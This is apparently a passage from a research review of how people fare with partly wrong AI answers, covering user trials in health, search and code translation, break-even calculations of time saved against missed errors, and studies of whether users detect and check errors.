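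Participants had already received two rounds of good answers, which probably made the false ones more convincing than they would have been at the start. Many people encounter errors in products they use every day the same way, after a run of good answers. But an assistant instructed to deceive is wrong almost every time, so the 20% shows what can happen when an assistant answers a question wrongly, but doesn't indicate how often people will get wrong answers in ordinary use.

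### Trials in which nobody chose the errors

In some trials, people use a real tool, and any errors are the tool's own. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) compared Google with the free version of Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web and writes an answer. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, used one or the other to find health services and benefits for fictional patients. In one scenario, a man who used a wheelchair wanted to know whether he could get a travel allowance.

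Average accuracy across the eight tasks was 68% with Copilot and 66% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks: 84% named the right service for applying for aged care, versus 58% of Google users, and they listed an average of 4.7 of the six conditions for the allowance, versus 3.4. The differences on the other six tasks could be due to chance, but Copilot users did worse on all three of those that depended on a precise contact detail or address. For example, 64% gave a correct helpline number, versus 79% of Google users. Like the consulate's processing time, such details may appear on only a few pages.

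The trial provides little evidence about partly wrong answers because the researchers gave credit for correct information and took nothing off for incorrect information. A participant who listed two suitable clinics and one that had closed would get full marks. Copilot users also wrote longer responses, with a median of 158 characters compared with 65, perhaps because they could copy the text. Longer responses were more likely to include something correct, so the scoring may have favoured Copilot.

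In tests before the trial, Copilot alone scored 58%, ten points lower than people scored when using it in the trial. They may have checked its sources or asked better questions, or Copilot may have improved in the meantime. But in a much larger medical trial, people did far worse than the models they were using.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial in which 1,298 people in Britain were given descriptions of an illness and asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their normal source at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using the models did so less than 35% of the time. The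 odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people using their normal sources as for people using the models. The groups chose the right kind of care about equally often.

Besides believing false claims, people often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Even when a model did mention one, people didn't always include it in their answer. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, while people listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant. People could therefore hardly tell which of the models' suggestions to keep.

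In both trials, the model's accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how well people did with its help. The type of task also matters. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) gave 95 people either GPT-3.5 or a Google search tool and found no overall difference in accuracy. The GPT-3.5 group did better on a simple question about the first woman in space but worse when checking statements from a news article, because the chatbot often failed to correct mistakes in their prompts.

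### Documents can mislead people too

Comparisons like these can make documents look safer than they are. People with the search engine did well in the car experiment partly because a car's cargo space is a settled fact that many pages give correctly, whereas the answers to health questions are often less settled.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 261 people search for the answer to one of three medical questions. One group saw only ten links. Two other groups also saw an AI overview that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer, and one of these groups also had a chatbot that coached them in judging sources. People with only links were right 65.9% of the time, compared with 43.2% for those with the wrong overview and no coaching. These two groups were equally confident.

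The wrong overview did harm, but a third of the people with ordinary search results were also wrong. The search results leaned towards "yes". With links alone, about 40% of the snippets contained only a positive answer and 19% contained only a negative one. People also preferred positive snippets. Of the first results people clicked after a search, 56% had a purely positive snippet and only 2% had a purely negative one.

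That helped when the right answer was yes. Across all groups, 89% of people correctly concluded that melatonin helps with jet lag, although about two thirds of participants were shown a wrong overview. For the two treatments that don't work, antioxidants for female infertility and traction for back pain, only 42% and 33% were right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment works will find plenty of pages by people who believe in it or sell it, so adding more links to a wrong answer does not necessarily correct it.

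Reading more pages may not solve this either. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested four search engines and seven LLMs on 150 yes-or-no health questions. Many of the pages the search engines returned gave no clear answer. Among those that did, 80–90% were right, while the models were right about 80% of the time overall. The researchers then simulated a "lazy" searcher, who accepted the first answer found, and a "diligent" one, who went by the majority of three. The diligent searcher looked at about three times as many results but made no fewer wrong decisions. These were simulations, and a real reader might give more weight to a hospital's page than to a shop's.

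### How often the model has to be wrong to cancel the benefit

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose how often participants saw a wrong answer. One choice in five involved the 4Runner, and about three in ten of the extracted facts were false. Average accuracy therefore depends as much on the design as on the tools. In the car experiment, where one question in five was hard, participants averaged about 86% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with the search engine. If only one in fifty had been hard, they would have averaged 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with the search engine.

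The average advantage of generated text over documents depends on three quantities: *p*, the share of questions on which the model tends to fail; the gain, which is how much more accurate people are with generated text than with documents on the other questions; and the loss, which is how much less accurate they are with generated text on the questions where the model tends to fail. The average advantage is (1 − *p*) × gain − *p* × loss, which is zero when *p* equals gain ÷ (gain + loss).

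| Comparison | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues: GPT-3.5 answers or search results | 3 | 46 | 6% |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation or full article | 7 | 33 | 18% |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation or passages | 14 | 40 | 26% |
| Si and colleagues: explanation or passages | 8 | 19 | 30% |

If the model fails more often than the break-even share of 6%, people are more accurate with documents. The 6% refers to questions like the one about the 4Runner, on which only about half of the participants received a wrong answer, so it corresponds to roughly 3% of all answers being wrong. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the three-point gain may be due to chance, and without that gain even a few errors would make people more accurate with documents.

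The shares differ mainly because the documents differed in how much they helped. Search results answered the car question almost perfectly, so a wrong answer from the model made people much less accurate than they would have been with the search results. The Wikipedia passages left people close to guessing on the claims that the model got wrong, so its errors lowered their accuracy less. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors became more or less common, which they might not. It also ignores time, although someone might accept a slightly higher risk of error to save two minutes when choosing a restaurant but not when applying for a visa.

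Error rates for current products are both above and below these shares. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 descriptions of patients who needed emergency care, ordinary care or no professional care. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's health overviews, including some for which the physicians' criteria listed specific errors. Among those, the share with at least one inaccurate or harmful statement ranged from 13% for questions about possible emergencies to 35% for questions that tested whether the answer gave the right amount of detail.

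Neither figure can be used directly in the calculation. The ChatGPT test didn't involve users, so it can't show whether people would have followed the bad advice or found better advice by searching. The overview figure doesn't separate errors that would change a decision from those that wouldn't, and it doesn't count omissions.

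## Can a partly wrong answer still help someone finish a task?

A partly wrong answer can be a useful draft even if nobody should act on it without correcting it. Whether it saves any work depends on how long the task takes without it, how long the user takes to check and fix it, and what happens if an error gets through.

### Minutes saved and the cost of a missed error

Suppose an office worker has to summarise a contract for a colleague, which takes her 30 minutes alone. With an assistant's draft, she needs 15 minutes to read the text, check it against the contract and fix the mistakes she finds. If she misses an error, sorting out the consequences takes 120 minutes. These numbers are only an illustration, but the calculation works for any task:

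Net gain = time alone − time to read, check and fix − (chance of missing an error × cost of a missed error)

The draft saves her 30 − 15 = 15 minutes up front, but she loses 120 minutes if she misses an error. If she has a 10% chance of missing one, she saves 15 − 12 = 3 minutes on average. At 15%, she loses 3 minutes on average. She breaks even at 15 / 120 = 12.5%.

The chance that an error gets through depends on how often drafts contain errors and how often the reader catches them. If half of an assistant's drafts contain a serious error and the reader catches 80% of these errors, 10% of all drafts will still contain one after review. If the reader catches only 70%, the figure rises to 15%. An assistant that saves time for one reader can therefore waste it for another who is slightly less careful.

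These averages also differ from what she experiences. At a 10% miss rate, she typically saves 15 minutes on each of nine summaries and loses 105 minutes on the tenth. She sees the savings every time, but the loss is rare and may come weeks later, so she could easily overestimate how much the drafts help.

More checking can be worth the time. If five extra minutes of checking cut her miss rate from 15% to 5%, she gains 4 minutes (30 − 20 − 6) instead of losing 3.

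The formula assumes that she makes no mistakes when she writes the summary herself. If she would make an equally time-consuming mistake in 5% of summaries, working alone would take another 6 minutes on average, which adds 6 minutes to the draft's advantage. This correction can be large in practice because people working alone sometimes make more errors than the AI.

### Flawed translations of computer code

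Some of the earliest evidence that flawed output can help comes from programming. For *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Weisz, Muller and colleagues interviewed 11 software engineers at a large technology company. They showed each engineer a piece of Java code and a Python translation by TransCoder, an early AI model for translating code. The translation contained a faulty loop that made the program return wrong values. TransCoder's first attempt at a Java-to-Python translation was right only about 35% of the time.

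Several engineers found the bug during the interview. Their concerns about the code's quality were milder because they would test and review it before using it, as they already do with colleagues' code. None of them had worked with such a tool before, so the interviews show what they expected to do, not how well it would work.

A year later, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Better Together?*, tested this with 32 engineers. Each engineer translated two data structures (standard ways of organising data in a program) from Java to Python. The researchers chose tasks that nobody was likely to finish in the 30 minutes allowed for each. For one task, picked at random, the engineer also received either one or five translations by TransCoder. Half the engineers got better translations and half got worse ones, but every translation was seriously flawed. The share of methods (blocks of code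 that each do one job) that worked ranged from 11% to 67%.

| | Errors per line of code | Methods that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 0.63 | 31.4% |
| TransCoder's drafts, unedited | 0.37 | 47.1% |
| Engineers with drafts | 0.31 | 50.9% |

Engineers produced much better code with the drafts than without them. Most of the improvement came from the drafts themselves, since an unedited draft was usually better than the code an engineer wrote alone. Seventeen of the 32 engineers lowered the error rate of the drafts they received, six left it unchanged, and nine raised it, mostly slightly. As a group, they reduced errors per line but didn't significantly increase the share of methods that worked.

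Engineers with the better drafts ended up with fewer errors, 0.22 per line compared with 0.40 for those with the worse ones. Getting five drafts instead of one didn't improve the code, and it made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding. Comparing five nearly identical files takes time and doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find.

This experiment can't show how much time the drafts saved, because everyone had the same half hour. The engineers felt the drafts made them faster, but they rated the task about as demanding with the drafts as without. Some of the advantage might also disappear with a longer deadline, since unaided engineers lost points for methods they hadn't reached. TransCoder is long out of date, and a current assistant would probably make far fewer mistakes on these tasks. The result is still a useful example of people getting more done with a draft in which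 about half the methods were broken.

### Code that is nearly right

Programmers often see value in code that doesn't work. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked professional programmers to rate short Python programs written by five models, including three versions of OpenAI's Codex, and analysed ratings from 46 of them. Of the 213 programs that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) as at least somewhat useful. In one example, a program for counting even and odd numbers failed, but adding one call to a function that removes minus signs fixed it.

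The programmers' ratings of usefulness correlated more strongly with their ratings of how easy the code would be to fix (0.94) than with accuracy (0.87). A program with one missing function call fails a pass-or-fail test just like a program that is wrong throughout, although the first takes seconds to repair. When Dibia and colleagues combined the test result with a measure of how closely the code resembled a correct solution, the new score predicted usefulness better than the test result alone (a correlation of 0.70 instead of 0.62).

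The 42% is probably not typical, because the researchers deliberately included many programs that failed their tests but looked similar to a correct solution. The programmers also had a correct solution next to each program, so they could find the mistakes by comparing the two, and they did not have to repair anything. The ratings therefore reflect the time people expect to spend fixing an error they can see, but not the time it takes to find one or the risk of missing it.

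### Accurate models that don't help

Good output does not always help. In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people did no better with an LLM than with their normal sources.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their normal sources | up to about 48% | no significant difference from people using the models |

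The 48% is an estimate based on the difference in odds that the researchers reported. The models' own answers could also be partly wrong in an important way, since they nearly always named a relevant condition but were wrong about how urgently the patient needed care more than 40% of the time.

Much of the information was lost before the models gave their advice. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

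Judging by the totals, in roughly half of the conversations where a model suggested a relevant condition, the person did not write it down.

Doctors ask for the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The same paper argues that most tests of medical LLMs start too late, after someone has turned the patient's problem into a clear description. It also cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice for borderline cases when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

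Small differences in wording also mattered in the trial. Two people sent similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some people, however, managed to steer a conversation away from a mistake.

When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This suggests that much of the problem was how people described their symptoms and used the replies. A company that tests its assistant on simulated patients could therefore get results that are much too optimistic.

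The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But an experiment on exam questions shows that the help users get from a model doesn't necessarily improve as much as the model itself.

### How conversations add and remove errors

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of LLMs, into conversations. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants discussed a question with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, then chose an answer, and they earned ten cents for each correct one. The researchers also gave the models the same questions directly and had people answer some questions without help.

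Some participants answered each question alone before they could use the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The chatbot therefore helped more often than it harmed, although participants knew they would get a second attempt and may have put less effort into the first.

GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone. Among people using the models, the gap was nine points if they went straight to the chatbot and five if they first tried to answer without it. Someone choosing between the models by their test scores would therefore expect a much larger difference than users get. People with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model itself on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, people did worse than the model on 39% of questions and better on 44%.

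To find out how conversations introduce errors, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 trials but that people using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer only 36% of the time, and in those cases the person chose a different one. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In most of the conversations, the person hadn't started with a close copy of the question. They often asked something related and left out a detail that the model needed, such as a number in a maths problem. People in the medical trial similarly left out symptoms.

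The researchers also looked at conversations where people reached the right answer to a question that the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these (49% with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama), the model gave the right answer, so the way the person asked had probably helped. In about 10%, the model's answer went from wrong or unclear to right during the conversation. In others, the person chose the right answer even though the model never gave it, which happened more often with Llama.

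These percentages cover only conversations that ended well, so they don't show how often people overcame an error. Some of the successes were probably luck, because a person who ignores the chatbot and guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right. GPT-4o classified the conversations and may have misclassified some of them.

### Output that doesn't suit the task

An answer can be accurate and still need work. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) examined how 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney used AI in their coursework in the first semester of 2026. The students kept journals of 962 exchanges, in which they recorded each prompt and response, rated the response for accuracy, and described what they did about any flaws.

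The students described 172 interventions. In 128 of these (74%), the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too general, too complicated or outside the scope of the project. One student was designing a process for a medical device, and the response lacked context about the project. Only 29 (17%) involved something the student considered incorrect. A few involved both problems, and in 26 the researchers couldn't identify any specific fault.

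In the interventions where the journals made the student's action clear, students edited the output in 51% of cases, changed the prompt in 28%, asked for an explanation in 13%, and rejected the output in only 7%. The students therefore considered most of the flawed responses still useful as a starting point.

The students' journal entries don't show that unsuitable output is more common than incorrect output. The students decided what counted as a flaw, and someone who knows what their project is for can see that a response is too general but may not be able to tell that it is false. They rated 82% of responses as perfect, and some of those probably contained errors they missed. The journal also included questions about interventions only for responses that students had rated as flawed, so it could miss changes they made to accurate but unsuitable responses. The course focused on design rather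 than programming, which probably made suitability a more common concern than elsewhere.

Unsuitable output and hidden errors affect how much an AI answer helps in different ways. A student who sees that a response is too general has to spend a few minutes adding detail. If the student doesn't notice a false claim, they spend no time fixing it, but it may cause problems later.

### Errors that show themselves

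A draft is safer to use when its errors are easy to see. A program with a missing method fails as soon as something calls that method, but one with a wrong condition may run normally and produce a wrong result. Weisz and colleagues sorted every error in the code translation experiment by type. The counts below are approximate because they come from the percentages in the paper. A mistake that made a method fail its tests can appear in two rows.

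| Type of error | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Java expressions left in the Python code | 331 | 181 |
| Methods that failed their tests | 204 | 166 |
| Missing documentation | 179 | 54 |
| Mistranslated statements, such as a wrong condition | 112 | 281 |
| Missing code | 96 | 17 |
| Unnecessary code | 24 | 64 |
| Total | 946 | 763 |

TransCoder's drafts reduced the total number of errors by about a fifth, but mistranslated statements more than doubled. Engineers with drafts had more code in which to make mistakes, which probably explains some of that increase. Even so, the drafts removed many obvious errors and added others that are easy to overlook. One engineer pointed out that TransCoder sometimes turned "size − 1" into "size", which someone skimming the code could miss.

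Running the code would have exposed many of these errors, but many engineers didn't run it. Most written answers have no equivalent test. The traveller who reads that her visa will take three weeks may see no sign of the error until her passport fails to arrive on time.

### Whether the user could do the task alone

Someone who can't do a task alone has the most to gain from a draft. Two engineers in the translation experiment gave up on the version without AI after 13 and 17 minutes because they didn't know enough Python. One had written five lines of code and the other none. With drafts, both made good progress and improved on what TransCoder had written. Weisz and colleagues excluded these two unaided attempts from the main comparison and thus from the figures above for engineers working alone.

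These two were still experienced programmers. They couldn't easily write the Python code, but one read the draft closely enough to find errors and the other wrote tests for it. Most people in the medical trial had no comparable way to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The ability to judge a draft may therefore matter more than the ability to write one.

Relevant practice also seems to help. The odds of improving on their drafts were about 15 times as high for engineers who had used Python in the past month as for those who had used it only within the past year. With only 32 people, the size of that difference is very uncertain, but recent Python use was the only factor in the analysis that predicted success.

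Someone who is already good at a task has little to gain from a chatbot and more to lose. As a rough estimate from the *ChatBench* results, suppose people using the chatbot correct 54% of the answers they would have got wrong alone and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Someone who scores 50% alone would then rise to 72%, while someone who scores 95% would fall to about 88%. The break-even point is about 84%. This assumes that everyone corrects and spoils answers at the same rates, which is unlikely, because people who know a subject well should be better at recognising a wrong answer. The break-even point for experts is probably higher, but the potential gain still shrinks as people get better at the task alone.

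### Using some parts of an answer and not others

A wrong claim does less damage when the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it. In a form, for example, each field can be right or wrong separately. *OmniFill* (Aveni, Fox and Hartmann, 2023) tested a browser tool that used GPT-3.5 to suggest entries for online forms. In one task, 18 people edited staff records so that every phone number and T-shirt size followed a fixed format. The tool had to infer the formats from their earlier edits.

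An AI assistant suggested the right T-shirt size in 306 of the 347 cases that needed a change (88%) but did worse with phone numbers. People could accept the size and type the phone number themselves. They also used partly correct suggestions. Of the 16 people who received suggestions that changed a phone number from one wrong format to another, 15 accepted at least one. They often then edited the number, because removing a country code from an otherwise correct number is quicker than reformatting all of it.

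This worked because people knew what the finished phone number should look like. In another task, they collected information about schools from websites, and the form had a question about which grades each school taught. For 15 of the 18 people, the tool suggested an answer at least once when the text they had collected didn't contain one. Only one person explicitly rejected such a suggestion. The guesses were mostly right, but they looked the same as suggestions taken from the school's website. Several participants said they would notice an obvious mistake but might miss a phone number with a wrong digit.

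An error in one claim can make another unreliable. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that visa processing takes three weeks and that her visa will therefore arrive before her flight. If the first claim is wrong, she can't rely on the second. If the same answer correctly says that a courier will return her passport, that information is still useful. An answer with several independent facts can still be useful despite one error, but a calculation or an argument may not be, because every later step depends on the mistake.

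### What a missed error costs

A missed error can take more time to deal with than a partly wrong answer saves. In the contract example, the draft saved 15 minutes before counting any missed errors. The table shows how often the office worker could miss an error before the draft stopped saving time.

| Cost of a missed error | Break-even chance of missing one |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None: the draft always saves time |
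| 1 hour | 25% |
| 2 hours | 12.5% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |
| 50 hours | 0.5% |

If a draft saves a user 15 minutes and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, she could miss one every time and still save five minutes. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday message is in roughly this situation. If a mistake takes 50 hours to fix, a draft that misleads the user once in 100 uses would, on average, lose her more time than it saves.

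The person who saves time may not be the one harmed by the error. If the colleague relies on the summary and agrees to the wrong terms, the draft could save the office worker 15 minutes and still leave the company worse off. Some harms are also hard to measure in minutes. In the medical trial, telling someone with a bleed around the brain to lie down could lead to their death, and no plausible time saving would make up for that.

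An answer can still be useful when the stakes are high if the user knows which claim matters. Suppose asking the assistant saves the traveller ten minutes compared with reading the consulate's website, and missing her flight would set her back the equivalent of 20 hours. If there is a 5% chance that a wrong processing time makes her miss it, she loses 50 minutes on average by using the answer. If looking up that one figure takes two minutes and reduces the risk to 0.5%, she gains two minutes on average instead. She doesn't need to check the courier, because a mistake about how her passport is returned wouldn't make her miss the flight.

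## Do users notice errors and check answers?

To correct the wrong processing time, the traveller has to doubt it, decide to look it up and find a page with the right figure. Researchers have studied all of these steps, but mostly in separate experiments.

### Spotting a false claim

In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice errors when asked directly how accurate an answer is. In September and October 2023, 96 crowdworkers in the United States each read ten short answers to questions such as how often to run to lose weight. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise relevant passages, edited the summaries by hand, and made four versions of each answer: correct with a valid source, correct without a source, wrong with a source that didn't support it, and wrong without a source. Each worker saw only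 one version of an answer.

One question came from someone who liked hiking and Malbec wine. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the wrong one recommended Penedès in Spain and praised its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce. One version of the wrong answer also linked to a real page about wine tours in Penedès, which would have looked right to a reader who clicked.

The workers rated each answer's factual correctness and their confidence in its accuracy on four-point scales, and most ratings were threes and fours. A missing or invalid source made no detectable difference to either rating, although workers were free to open the links. Factual errors had a tiny but statistically significant effect on ratings of correctness (p = 0.014), so Łajewska and colleagues' conclusion that users can't recognise them is slightly too strong. The effect also varied between questions,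 so workers may have noticed some errors and missed others.

The researchers meant these errors to be easy to spot and expect real ones to be harder. However, the workers earned $3 for the whole task, knew little about most of the topics and had no trip to plan, so someone about to book a flight to Spain might read more carefully than they did.

In a second experiment, 27 workers read answers that left out a point of view. One question was how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. The full answer described the damage to his reputation and its partial recovery. Another version mentioned his achievements but focused on the scandal, and a third covered only the damage. Workers noticed this problem. They rated the one-sided answers as less diverse and less balanced, and were less satisfied with them.

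One-sidedness is probably easier to notice because it is visible in the text. An answer about a president's legacy that contains only criticism looks incomplete even to someone who knows little about him. But the sentence about Penedès looks wrong only to a reader who knows something about Spanish wine. Many omissions are just as hard to notice. The answer Mery Caldass got about Puerto Rico, for example, would have looked complete to anyone who had never heard of the ESTA.

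Workers cared about accuracy. Their satisfaction with an answer had a correlation of 0.63 with how correct they thought it was. But errors had no detectable effect on their satisfaction, because they hardly noticed them.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't tell whether a claim is true can still suspend judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this less often when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

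The researchers deliberately had the AI give bad advice by asking about details that hardly appear in online text and using a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got the hardest question wrong, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice on very hard questions, but they don't measure how often current assistants give it.

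In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, access to AI reduced accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were more confident when no money was at stake, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for people without it.

Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the experiment in which these participants were reminded of the rules before every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

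| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people consulted the AI for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and they declined to answer slightly more often. Going by these figures, they still lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, whereas people without AI lost about 3 cents and anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

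In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results. People who saw the answer with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 7% right. Those who saw no advice declined 35% and got 27% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually had good answers from chatbots, and doesn't know what colour a cartoon turtle is, has some reason to accept the AI's answer. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

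The fall in accuracy is harder to defend. On at least 18 of every 100 questions, people with AI gave a wrong answer when they would have given a right one without it. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so some of those right answers may have come from memory and others from a quick search. If many came from searches, the AI lowered accuracy partly by making people less likely to search.

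### Wrong answers that a reader could check by thinking

People can't work out some facts by reasoning, such as the colour of a football kit in a film. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people could solve without looking anything up, but that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents. Adding the prices is enough to expose the error, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents.

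In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a university laboratory tried to solve seven puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

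People without the AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They propose that AI now works as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. Their three experiments with logic puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

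The 80% figure also probably overstates how common surrender was. The AI's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people working alone, who got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who followed the AI would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy, from 46% for people working alone to 32% when the AI was wrong, is a better measure of the harm. It means people solved about 14 fewer puzzles in every 100 when the AI gave a wrong answer. The experiment also recorded only people's answers, not how much thought they gave them, so some may have read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

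AI errors that people could have caught with a little arithmetic made them less accurate but no less confident. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. The overall pattern persisted in two further experiments, one with time pressure and one with rewards and feedback.

### Deciding to check

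Yazan and colleagues made it easy for 199 people to check a chatbot's answers, because people at home can usually use a search engine. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 and links to its sources. The chatbot's answer was wrong for three of the six questions.

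A button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question in a new tab, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

Most people either checked on every question or never checked. 82 people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did on some questions. Differences between people, rather than between questions, explained nearly all of the variation in checking.

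People were also no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. This fits the finding that readers hardly notice factual errors. A false claim that doesn't look false can't prompt a check, so whether people check depends on habit.

People were more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. This resembles the skepticism about certain kinds of content that Blanchard and colleagues describe, but it didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who thought the question was hard were more likely to reject the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong. People also rated how hard the question was for a chatbot after answering it, so what they found while checking may have influenced their ratings.

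Trust in chatbots predicted checking better than the style or accuracy of the answer did. People with high trust opened fewer outside pages and were more likely to send the chatbot a message, so they tended to check its answer by asking it again. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, though they treat it as trust that people brought to the experiment. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found three wrong would probably report less trust, so some of the relationship may come from checking reducing trust. The split between people who always checked and people who never did comes from the browser records, so it doesn't depend on the questionnaire.

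The sample may not be typical, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may be unusually comfortable with technology or unusually willing to follow instructions.

### What people say they do

Surveys are more reassuring about how carefully people use AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open question then covered whether, why and how people check its results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

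People meant different things by "checking". Only 25% described comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine, a website or a second AI tool. Others read it through for mistakes or considered its relevance and tone. The question was open, so some people may have compared sources without mentioning it. But the 75% includes many people whose checks wouldn't reveal a wrong processing time.

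About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues note that these people could skip checking when the only errors are hard to detect. Examples of such errors are the claim about Malbec from Penedès and a three-week processing time.

People who didn't check often had understandable reasons. Some used AI only for fun or for unimportant tasks. Others trusted it because it draws on so much data, or stopped checking after a run of good answers. Several said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to save time.

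### Reported and observed checking

Browser records from Yazan and colleagues' experiment show that about 72% of participants opened at least one other page during the six questions. This is close to the 75% of survey respondents who told Kelley and colleagues that they check, but the experiment made checking unusually likely. Participants had a search button on every page, a tutorial on how to use it and a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that the extension was recording them. People in a hurry at home have none of these prompts and probably check less.

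People also seem to think their checking is more selective than it is. After the same experiment, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The largest group, 115 people, said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Yet only 54 had opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not for others. Some of the 115 may have found all six questions doubtful, or none of them.

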